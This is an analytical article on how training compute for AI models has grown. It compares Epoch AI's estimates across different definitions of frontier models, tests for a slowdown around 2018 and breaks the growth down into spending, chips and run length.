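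The mix of fields has shifted too. The full database, including models that aren't notable, has 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, and 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from the years since. Training compute has grown faster for language models than for the others, so their rising share would push up the combined slope even if the growth rate within each field stayed the same.

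As a rough calculation, suppose changes in selection had gradually raised the compute of the typical model in the sample tenfold between 2010 and 2025, relative to a constant selection rule. The true growth rate would then be about 4.0 times a year instead of 4.7, and the doubling time 6.0 months instead of 5.4. Such changes could easily explain the differences among the published estimates for notable models, but they couldn't turn a six-month doubling time into one of 3.4 months.

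Missing compute figures bias the trend in the opposite direction. Epoch AI drops every model without a compute estimate before it fits the trend. This does not bias the result if the gaps are random, but recent gaps are concentrated among large commercial models, and leaving out large models at the end of the period flattens the line. For example, the list of 428 has no version of Google's Gemini later than February 2024, although Google kept releasing new ones.

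Nobody has measured how far these opposing biases cancel out. They also affect work that builds on such data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2028, lists selection effects in its database as a limitation. Gaps in disclosure have the greatest effect at the top of the compute range, where a few companies train nearly all the models.

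## Three definitions of the frontier and the test for a slowdown

The record runs and the broad sample cannot settle whether the largest models slowed down as a group, because there are so few records that one project can change the measured growth rate, and most notable models lie far below the frontier. Researchers have therefore tried to pick out a middle group of very large models, defined by how far a model's compute lies above the average of its time, how close it comes to the record, or its rank. The growth rates they report range from 2.3 to 5.3 times a year, although all the data come from versions of one database.

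### Distance above the average

Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called a model large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. The standard deviation measures how widely the models spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 22 percent of models would meet this threshold. In their data, 20 of the 83 models from 2016 onward met it.

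Training compute for this group grew 2.3 times a year (95 percent interval 1.6 to 3.0) between September 2015 and early 2022, doubling every 9.9 months. The researchers list 13 models that could reasonably fall on either side of the threshold, including OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E. They therefore repeated the fit with lower thresholds.

| Selection | Models | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
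|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |
| 0.76 standard deviations, 2016 to 2022 | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6 to 21.9 |
| 0.6 standard deviations, 2016 to 2022 | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 |
| 0.54 standard deviations, 2016 to 2022 | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 |

The threshold makes little difference. Lowering it slightly slows growth in both the large group and the group of smaller models left behind, whose doubling time lengthens from 6.0 to 6.7 months. Both slow because most of the 13 borderline models date from 2019 or later. Reclassifying them takes the largest recent models out of the smaller group and adds the smallest recent models to the large group, so both trend lines end lower.

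The choice of period matters more. Training compute doubled every 3.0 months across the seven large-scale models from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero, and every 8.7 months (interval 5.4 to 14.6) across the 15 from AlphaZero onward. A single trend line through the whole group gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, longer than in either period, because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, near the end of the early period, used far more compute than the models at the start of the later one. The 10.7-month figure therefore understates how fast compute grew after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues also warn that, with so few models, the apparent slowdown might be noise.

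### A tenth of the record

In *Scaling AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) kept only models that used at least 10 percent as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI later described these as models "within 10%" of the record, which would normally mean at least 90 percent of it. With AlphaGo Zero's 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP as the record, Lohn's rule admits every model that used at least 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, including AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³. A 90 percent rule would exclude AlphaStar and only just admit GPT-3. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses the same factor of ten as Lohn, and its median forecast is 14 to 16 models within that range in the coming years.

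Lohn fitted a straight line and a kinked line to Epoch AI's data as of November 2023. The kinked line, with slower growth after the break, scored better by 32 points on the Bayesian Information Criterion. On the scale he uses, a difference below 2 is insignificant and one between 5 and 10 is strong evidence. Using the Akaike Information Criterion, a similar score, he puts the chance that the straight line is better at one in fifty million. He attributes the slowdown to diminishing returns from larger models.

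He also points to the widening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, of about 250, 500 and 1,000 days. This is weak evidence, because compute can also grow more over a longer gap. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 used more than 60 times as much compute as GPT-3, so compute doubled about every five and a half months during the roughly 1,000 days between them.

The main weakness of Lohn's rule is that a single model sets the bar. Between AlphaGo Lee in January 2016 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the record rose about 180-fold, and the bar rose with it from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 3.4 × 10²² FLOP. Models below the new bar were then excluded from the sample, even if they were large by the standards of a year earlier. An error in the estimate for one record run would change which later models count.

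### The running top ten

Ranking is less exposed to this problem. If two extreme models take two of the ten places, the bar only moves from the tenth-largest to the eighth-largest of the other models. This is partly why Epoch AI adopted the top-ten rule. It also finds the rule simpler, less sensitive to models with very little compute, and closer to what people usually mean by the frontier.

Under this definition, training compute grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024 (interval 4.9 to 5.7), doubling every five months. Epoch AI also applied the old threshold of 0.76 standard deviations to the 2024 data and got 3.7 times a year (3.4 to 4.0), doubling every 6.4 months. Both estimates use the same database and period, so the difference comes from the definition alone. Compounded over those 14 years, the difference is a factor of nearly 180.

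The likely reason is that the two rules select different shares of the field. A threshold in standard deviations selects roughly the top quarter at any time, so the group tends to move with the average model. Notable models as a whole grew 4.1 times a year. As developers released more models each year, the top ten became a smaller and more extreme share of the total, which adds to the measured growth. The old rule also compares a model with others published up to two years later, so the model's status can change after release, whereas its rank at release depends only on earlier models.

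The terms "large-scale" and "frontier" have changed meaning since 2022. Epoch AI's current data page defines a large-scale model as any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that also appears in some AI regulation. A fixed threshold makes models easy to count, but it would understate growth at the frontier because models that are small for their time keep entering the group. Another version of the page defines frontier models as the top five instead of the top ten.

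### Fitting a break

A single growth rate for the whole period can't show whether growth slowed partway through, so Epoch AI fitted the frontier models with the same four curves as the notable models: simple, kinked, discontinuous and hyperbolic. In the kinked curve, the second line has to start where the first one ends, while the discontinuous curve can also jump or drop at the break. Epoch AI labels the kinked curve "discrete acceleration" in its results tables, even where growth slows.

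For the kinked and discontinuous curves, the program also has to find the break date. It fits the lines for each possible date and keeps the date with the lowest BIC. Epoch AI rules out dates that would leave fewer than ten models on one side, because a line can follow a handful of points almost exactly and produce a false break. Such limits are standard. The manual entry for a similar test in the statistics program Stata, *estat sbsingle*, cites a recommendation to exclude the first and last 15 percent of observations, or 15 models at each end of a sample of 100.

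For curves like these, and leaving out a constant, the score is

BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models and k the number of fitted parameters. With 100 models, every extra parameter adds 4.6 points, so a more flexible curve has to reduce the error enough to outweigh that.

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes BIC as a rough way to approximate the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which data multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another. A BIC difference of D corresponds to a Bayes factor of about e^(D/2). If both hypotheses started out equally likely, a difference of 2 means odds of less than 3 to 1, a difference of 10 means about 150 to 1, and Lohn's difference of 32 means about nine million to 1. By a common convention, a difference above 10 is very strong evidence.

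Those odds are too high when the break date comes from the same data. The economist Lawrence Christiano warned that standard significance levels overstate the evidence for a break if researchers pick the date after looking at the series. A search over many dates will usually find one where the trend seems to bend, even in a steady series with some noise. Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) contrast the classic test, which assumes a known date, with newer tests that take the largest result over all candidate dates. The newer tests set a higher threshold for a break. BIC treats the date as an ordinary parameter at most, so it doesn't fully correct for the search.

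Epoch AI partly addresses this with the bootstrap. It drew 1,000 resamples of the models and recorded the best break date and growth rate in each, so the spread of the growth rates includes some of the uncertainty about the date. Fixing the date would make the results look more precise than they are. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, ran a similar search on its own trend and found that holding the break date fixed narrowed the interval for the doubling time after the break.

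As a separate check, Epoch AI again used cross-validation, fitting each curve to nine tenths of the models and using it to predict the rest. A flexible curve that only fits noise predicts the remaining models poorly.

### Growth before and after 2018

Epoch AI ran the comparison twice, first without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and then with them. The table lists the growth rate after the break, or over the whole period for the simple curve. The prediction error is the mean squared error in cross-validation, in squared orders of magnitude.

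| Sample and curve | BIC | Prediction error | Growth per year | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two programs: simple | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) | none |
| Without: kinked | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| Without: discontinuous | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.0) | August 2018 (September 2014 to June 2020) |
| Without: hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | rising | none |
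| With the two programs: simple | 239.3 | 0.74 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) | none |
| With: kinked | 201.4 | 0.63 | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| With: discontinuous | 195.1 | 0.60 | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.3) | June 2018 (December 2016 to April 2019) |
| With: hyperbolic | 276.1 | 1.02 | rising | none |

(The tables in Epoch AI's appendix label the intervals as 90 percent, but the accompanying text calls them 80 percent.)

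Both curves with a break score better than the simple one in every resample, with or without the AlphaGo programs. The hyperbolic curve scores at least 36 points worse each time, so the frontier shows no sign of the continuous acceleration that Epoch AI couldn't rule out for notable models.

Epoch AI prefers to summarize the trend with the kinked curve that excludes the two programs, which gives growth of 4.2 times a year since 2018. It reports growth of 6.9 times a year (5.9 to 8.0) among frontier models from 2010 to June 2020. That period includes more than two years after the estimated break, so the rate before the break was probably at least as high. The doubling time lengthened from a little over four months to just under six. This slowdown is much milder than the one in the record runs, and it brought frontier growth close to the pace of notable models as a whole.

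Cross-validation supports a break only weakly. Without the AlphaGo programs, replacing a straight line with a kinked curve lowers the prediction error from 0.53 to 0.51, so the typical miss shrinks from a factor of 5.3 to 5.2. The discontinuous curve predicts slightly worse than the straight line. In a sample of 100 models, the kinked curve's 21-point advantage in BIC would correspond to about a quarter less squared error on the models used for the fit, but hardly any of that gain carries over to models left out of it. This is probably partly because frontier models scatter so widely that a modest bend in the trend barely helps predict any single one.

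Epoch AI was more cautious about Google DeepMind's largest models, keeping the simple trend when BIC also favored a break but cross-validation didn't. For the frontier as a whole, both favor a break, though without the AlphaGo programs the improvement in cross-validation is small enough to be chance.

### How two AlphaGo programs bend the line

Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because they spent most of their compute on simulated games, and it considers such systems unrepresentative of modern machine learning. Removing points because they distort a fit is always questionable, so the results that include them matter too.

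Including the two programs lowers the kinked curve's estimate of recent growth from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Both programs appeared in 2017, just before the estimated break, and they raise the end of the first line. A kinked curve can't drop at the break, so its second line starts from the raised level and needs a gentler slope to fit the later models. The discontinuous curve can drop there, and its estimate changes less, from 4.8 without the two programs to 4.4 with them.

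Epoch AI says in its main text that the kinked curve fits best when the sample includes the AlphaGo programs, but its own table and a footnote show that the discontinuous curve fits better. Its BIC is 6.3 points lower, equivalent to odds of about 23 to 1 in its favor. Choosing the curve with the lowest BIC for each sample gives recent growth of 4.4 times a year with the two programs and 4.2 without them. Excluding them therefore changes the estimated recent growth rate much less than the contrast between 3.3 and 4.2 suggests.

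About one in seven bootstrap resamples contains neither program by chance. This probably helps explain why the interval around 3.3 extends to 4.1, almost as high as the estimate that excludes both programs.

The two programs supply much of the evidence for a break. Without them, the kinked curve's advantage over the simple one falls from 38 points to 21, and the discontinuous curve's advantage falls from 44 to 19. An advantage of 21 points still corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to 1, which is strong evidence even after a large discount for the search over dates.

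### The date, shape and size of the slowdown

The result holds for every cutoff Epoch AI tested for the running list, from the top five models to the top 20. Growth over the whole period stayed between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year, and the discontinuous curve beat the simple one in all resamples, by 38 to 53 points. These samples overlap heavily, since every top-five model is also a top-20 model. They also appear to include the two AlphaGo programs, because the top-ten result is close to the one with them. The check supports the choice of a top-ten cutoff but adds little evidence for the weaker result without the two programs.

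Lohn's analysis is a more useful comparison because it selects models by a different rule, and it also strongly favors a slowdown. The two studies are not fully independent, since both use Epoch AI's database and would share any errors in its coverage or estimates. But the finding that growth at the frontier slowed in the late 2010s is fairly robust, because it holds under a different definition of the frontier, without the two largest outliers, and across a range of cutoffs.

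The date of the slowdown is much less certain. The best estimate for the kinked curve is January 2018, but without the AlphaGo programs its interval covers almost three years. For the discontinuous curve, the interval covers almost six years, from September 2014 to June 2020. The narrowest interval in the table, December 2016 to January 2018, is for the kinked curve with both programs included, so much of its precision depends on two models. An explanation of the slowdown therefore can't rely on matching it to an event in a particular month or even year.

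The data also can't establish the shape of the change. Without the AlphaGo programs, the kinked curve has a better BIC score than the discontinuous one by less than 2 points, a negligible difference. The kinked curve implies that growth slowed permanently, while the discontinuous curve implies a break in level followed by growth of 4.8 times a year, not far below the average of 5.3 for the whole period. The difference matters for forecasts, since after ten years the discontinuous curve's growth rate leads to runs about four times as large as the kinked curve's.

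The size of the slowdown also depends on this choice of curve, but the recent growth rate is easier to estimate than the change from the earlier rate. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted a simple trend, which requires no break date, to frontier models from 2018 onward and again found growth of about 4.2 times a year. The result was similar for the top five, ten and 15 models and for starting years from 2017 to 2019.

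Epoch AI also checked its 2024 estimates against the largest models of 2023. It started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and asked how large the biggest model should have been when GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra came out, if compute had grown four or five times a year. The same calculation for the growth rates discussed above gives these predictions:

| Growth per year from GPT-3 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
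|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (large-scale models, 2022 paper) | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.3 times (kinked, with AlphaGo programs) | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4.2 times (kinked, without them) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5.3 times (simple, 2010 to 2024) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 6.9 times (frontier models before June 2020) | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Epoch AI's estimates for the models | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

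The close match at 4.2 times a year is partly circular, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models used to calculate that rate. The rates of 2.3 and 6.9 times a year are fairer tests because they are based entirely on models released before those two. Growth of 2.3 times a year predicts about one eighth of Gemini Ultra's estimated compute, and growth of 6.9 times a year predicts almost six times that estimate, so the true rate after GPT-3 was probably between those two rates. However, neither developer has published a compute figure, and if either estimate were three times too high or too low, the best-fitting rate would change to about three or about six times a year.

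Epoch AI's more recent figures show no further slowdown. On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the five largest language models grows five times a year, with an interval of four to six times. That interval includes the 4.2 times a year estimated for frontier models in 2024.

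## Language models and single companies

Epoch AI's current growth figure of five times a year covers only language models. Before 2019, such a figure would have excluded most of the largest training runs, which produced game-playing programs or image classifiers. Nearly all of the largest runs now produce language models, so growth rates for one type of model or one company depend heavily on whether the period includes this change.

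### Growth by type of model

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues divided 93 systems released since 2009 by field and fitted a trend to each group.

| Field | Systems | Doubling time | 95 percent interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 | 5.7 times |
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 | 4.0 times |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | no consistent trend | – |
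| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 | 3.4 times |

"Other" combines fields with fewer than ten systems each, such as speech, robotics and recommendation. The intervals for language and vision overlap, so the evidence that language models grew faster is weak. The two lines also seem to cover different periods. The vision line rises by seven orders of magnitude, which takes almost 12 years at its fitted rate. The language line rises by a little over six, which takes about eight years, so the language data probably begin around 2013.

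For games, Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the data may be too sparse, that different games may amount to different fields, or that nobody was systematically scaling up game-playing systems. Later estimates vary widely between systems. On Epoch AI's list of 428 notable models, the poker program Pluribus used 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in July 2019, and AlphaStar used 1.7 million times as much three months later. No game-playing system on the list has passed AlphaStar since.

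The largest vision models kept growing, but more slowly than the largest language models. Facebook's image classifier ResNeXt-101 32x48d used 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in May 2018, and Google's ViT-22B used 22 times as much in February 2023, a doubling time of 13 months. Over the same period, the compute of the largest language model on the list rose about 400-fold, doubling every six and a half months.

### How language models caught up

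Epoch AI found in 2024 that training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024 (90 percent interval 7.4 to 12.2). The doubling time of 3.7 months is close to OpenAI's 2018 figure, and the annual growth factor is more than twice that of notable models overall. Epoch AI started the series at the Transformer's publication because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models.

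Its explanation is that language models were catching up. They started small, grew quickly as they became popular, and slowed once they were as large as the biggest models in other fields. A developer whose models are far below the frontier can multiply their compute by using as much hardware as other projects already do, but growth at the frontier requires a larger run than anyone has attempted.

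The trend for the ten largest language models supports this account. A single exponential gives growth of 10.0 times a year, but a curve with a kink around June 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared, fits better. After the kink, growth slows to 5.0 times a year (3.1 to 7.3). The kinked curve scores 15 points better on BIC and outperforms the single exponential in 98 percent of bootstrap resamples. It also lowers cross-validation error by 18 percent, compared with 4 percent for the 2018 break in the overall frontier without the AlphaGo programs.

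The growth rate after the break is less certain. A discontinuous curve fits equally well and gives 6.7 times a year (3.5 to 9.3), and Epoch AI accepts that the evidence is consistent with growth of up to seven times a year. The date of the break is also uncertain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Across all notable language models, a single exponential still scores best, but these models typically lie a factor of about 50 above or below the line, and that much scatter can easily hide a change in the growth rate.

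Epoch AI's list of 428 models shows the catch-up more directly. The table compares the compute of the tenth-largest language model with that of the tenth-largest model of any kind at four dates.

| Date | Tenth-largest language model | Tenth-largest model of any kind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the Transformer, June 2017 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 1,000 |
| End of 2018 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10 |
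| Just after GPT-3, May 2020 | 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.5 |
| End of 2021 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |

In June 2017, the language model ranked tenth by training compute still dated from 2010. By June 2020, language models had almost caught up with other fields. The compute needed to rank tenth among language models then grew 13-fold by the end of 2021, or about fivefold a year, in line with the kinked curve.

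One language model, however, had already reached the frontier. Google's translation system GNMT used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016, more than any earlier model on the list, and no language model passed it until RoBERTa Large in July 2019. A series that starts with the original Transformer in June 2017 leaves GNMT out, and shows compute rising about 42,000-fold in less than three years to GPT-3. From GNMT to GPT-3, compute rose only 48-fold in 44 months, or 2.9 times a year, so the largest language model run had much less catching up to do than the field as a whole.

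Since late 2021, almost every new model in the overall top ten has been a language model. Epoch AI's estimates of growth after 2020, about five times a year for top language models and 4.2 times a year for the frontier, therefore cover mostly the same models in recent years. The similarity between the two estimates does not independently confirm either one.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Epoch AI also fitted trends for three companies, using models that were among each company's ten largest when released. It counted earlier work from Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind as Google DeepMind's, and Facebook's models as Meta's. It left out Anthropic, a younger company with fewer releases.

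| Company | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 2.5 to 10.2 | 5.0 months |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9 times | 3.8 to 6.1 | 5.2 months |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1 times | 4.8 to 10.1 | 4.2 months |

All three intervals include growth of five times a year, so the companies may well have grown at the same rate. OpenAI's interval is so wide that its doubling time could be anywhere from about three and a half to nine months.

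Meta's higher rate probably reflects a catch-up of its own. On the list of 428 models, the company's largest run grew 155-fold between a translation model in July 2017 and the ResNeXt image classifier in May 2018. Over the next six years, up to Llama 3 70B in April 2024, it grew about 900-fold, or 3.1 times a year. Including Llama 3.1 405B, released three months later, raises the rate to 3.8 times a year, so a single release can noticeably change a company's growth rate even over six years.

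Epoch AI examined whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration at Google DeepMind and concluded that it was consistent with Google's existing trend. The model used almost seven times as much compute as PaLM 2, which Google had released seven months earlier. Curves with a break in January 2018 score 26 to 34 points better on BIC than a single exponential. After the break, the kinked curve gives growth of 3.5 times a year, slower than the long-run rate, and the discontinuous curve gives 5.2 times, slightly faster. However, both predict models left out of the fit slightly worse than the single exponential does.

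### Why five GPT models are too few

Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models appears to have grown 10.9 times a year, twice as fast as for the company's top models in general. That estimate is based on only five models and has an interval of 4.0 to 62.6. Epoch AI considers it too noisy to use and notes that a slowing trend would fit the five models better.

The figure is sensitive to which models are included. A rough refit using current compute estimates for GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gives growth of 11.7 times a year, and dropping GPT-1 cuts this to 6.8. The steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each multiplied compute by roughly 70 to 170, but the time between releases grew from under nine months to almost three years.

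Epoch AI's Josh You said in the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a hundredfold increase in training compute every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic. Spreading the increase over three years would still require capacity to grow about fivefold a year.

The pattern broke in 2025, when GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to pass GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra seems to have done so by a wide margin. New York Times figures that Parekh cites in *AI* (2026) put its training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 million times GPT-1's. That works out to growth of roughly ninefold a year since GPT-1 in 2018, but only about threefold a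 year since GPT-4 in 2023.

### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Epoch AI tested its summary figure, growth of four to five times a year, by extrapolating from GPT-3 to the largest models of 2023. For GPT-4, which came out 2.8 years after GPT-3, those rates predict 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's own estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵. For Gemini Ultra, which came out 3.5 years after GPT-3, they predict 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.2 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5.0 × 10²⁵. Both ends of each range are within a factor of two of the estimate. The estimates imply growth of 4.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.2 times a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

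A forecaster in June 2020 would have had much less evidence. Training compute for earlier models had grown 3.2 times a year among notable models and 6.9 times a year among frontier models, a range of roughly three to seven. Predictions of Gemini Ultra's compute across that range differ by up to a factor of twenty. Epoch AI's estimate falls within the predictions, but so would models of very different sizes. Epoch AI describes five times a year as similar to the frontier trend before 2020, which doesn't match its own figure of 6.9.

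The choice of starting model matters even more. If compute had grown four times a year from AlphaGo Zero instead of GPT-3, Gemini Ultra would have used 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 30 times the estimate. The test from GPT-3 works because it starts near the end of the plateau in record runs. Compute grew about four to five times a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, provided the estimates for the later models are about right. Epoch AI rates its figures for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as low-precision in its table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

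### The estimate in November 2026

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows training compute growing five times a year, or doubling every 5.2 months. The interval of four to six times a year is narrower than the 2024 interval for top language models, partly because fitting a simple trend from 2020 onward doesn't require estimating a break date.

The sample has also changed, from the ten largest language models in the 2024 analysis to the five largest in the current figure. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* used a similar sample for another analysis. It contained 42 models that work with language, all from 2020 or later and among the five largest by training compute when published. The switch from ten to five probably matters little, since it barely changed the growth rate for frontier models of all kinds in the 2024 data. Starting in January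 2020 could raise the rate slightly, because the first few months fall before the estimated end of the catch-up.

Epoch AI also says that the trend among the top five has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At fivefold annual growth, that would take 5.7 years, from January 2020 to about September 2025. Another year at that rate would have raised the factor to about 50,000. Epoch AI may therefore have fitted the trend mainly to models released before the end of 2025, even though the dashboard is more recent.

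The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, which implies growth of 4.2 times a year over the five years between them. Epoch AI's research summary also describes it as the largest known run.

If the New York Times figure is right, GPT-6 Astra used about twice as much compute as Grok 4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. But if compute had grown four to five times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, three to four times as much as GPT-6 Astra used. Two record runs are weak evidence of a slowdown, and a larger run may have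 gone unreported. The estimates for recent models are also in doubt, especially since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its Claude models from that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

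## Cost and hardware accounts: what the growth is made of

A developer can train a model with more compute by spending more on the run or by getting more computation for each dollar. The two effects multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. If spending on the largest run triples in a year and price-performance rises by half, training compute grows 4.5 times. Cost estimates can therefore show how much of the growth came from larger budgets, and records of chips and data centers help check the compute estimates.

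On a log scale, growth in spending equals growth in compute minus growth in price-performance. In the 2022 data on notable models, training compute grew by about 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) puts growth in the price-performance of graphics chips at 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 0.53 for spending, or 3.4 times a year. Fitting a line to the estimated costs of 124 systems gave nearly the same result, 0.51. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because each cost estimate is the system's compute divided by the price-performance trend.

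Price-performance has risen faster more recently, by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, Epoch AI estimates, with an interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

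Developers have probably gained more FLOP per dollar than the usual price-performance figures suggest, because chips run faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Training compute counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no gain. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a policy brief with the same title as OpenAI's 2018 analysis, found that the price of full-precision computation had not fallen since 2017. Lower precision had still let Nvidia's newest chips train models two to three times faster.

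### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.17 a year since 2018. Epoch AI broke down this growth using the formula for estimating compute from chip time, fitting a separate exponential to the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80 percent interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
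| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40 percent |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33 percent |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27 percent |

Because the factors multiply, each share is the logarithm of one growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.17 times a year for training compute. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since some models have a known number of chips but no known training time, so each rate is estimated from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27 times a year (3.58 to 4.93), which is statistically indistinguishable from the growth in training compute.

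Utilization, the formula's fourth factor, adds little. Only 22 models had a utilization estimate. Among them, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and the lower end of the interval was no growth. If included, it would account for about 7 percent of total growth. The other factors' shares changed little when Epoch AI used the top five or top 15 models instead of the top ten, though the share from the number of chips rose to 48 percent in the top five. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the yearly growth factor for chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6.

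Almost three quarters of the growth in training compute came from spending more to run more chips for longer, and about a quarter came from faster chips. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

A separate Epoch AI analysis of top-five language models finds that training time has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020 (1.3 to 1.5), and attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer runs. These two figures don't match. The one-third share fits the rate of 1.53 in the table, whereas growth of 1.4 times a year would account for about 24 percent of the 4.17-fold growth at the frontier and 21 percent of the fivefold growth of top language models. Longer runs therefore contribute between a fifth and a third of the growth, depending on the sample.

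Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. At some point, a developer who needs a model by a given date does better to start later with better technology. Suppose technology improves at a continuous rate g, and the developer fixes the hardware and algorithms when the run starts. A run of T years then achieves an amount proportional to

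T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. That makes g about 1.4 and the best run length 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2). On the current trend, frontier language models would reach this limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

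### What the largest runs cost

The most detailed cost estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Chips keep some of their value after a run, so the researchers charge the run only for the value that its hardware loses during training. They start with the purchase price of the chips and servers, or an estimated production cost for Google's TPUs, and add about 23 percent for the network that connects them. They then reduce the value by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 28 percent, for each year between the hardware's release and the start of training. The cost of the run follows from the chip-hours:

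amortized cost per chip type ≈ starting value per chip × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the hardware loses value. Electricity is extra. By this formula, a three-month run uses up about 8 percent of the hardware's starting value, so buying the hardware costs far more than one run. The researchers estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the run cost $40 million.

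They applied the method to 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and December 2023, and found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling every nine months. Using cloud rental prices instead made the costs about twice as high but barely changed the growth rate. Leaving out models trained on TPUs changed the growth rate more, raising it to a factor of 3.0 a year.

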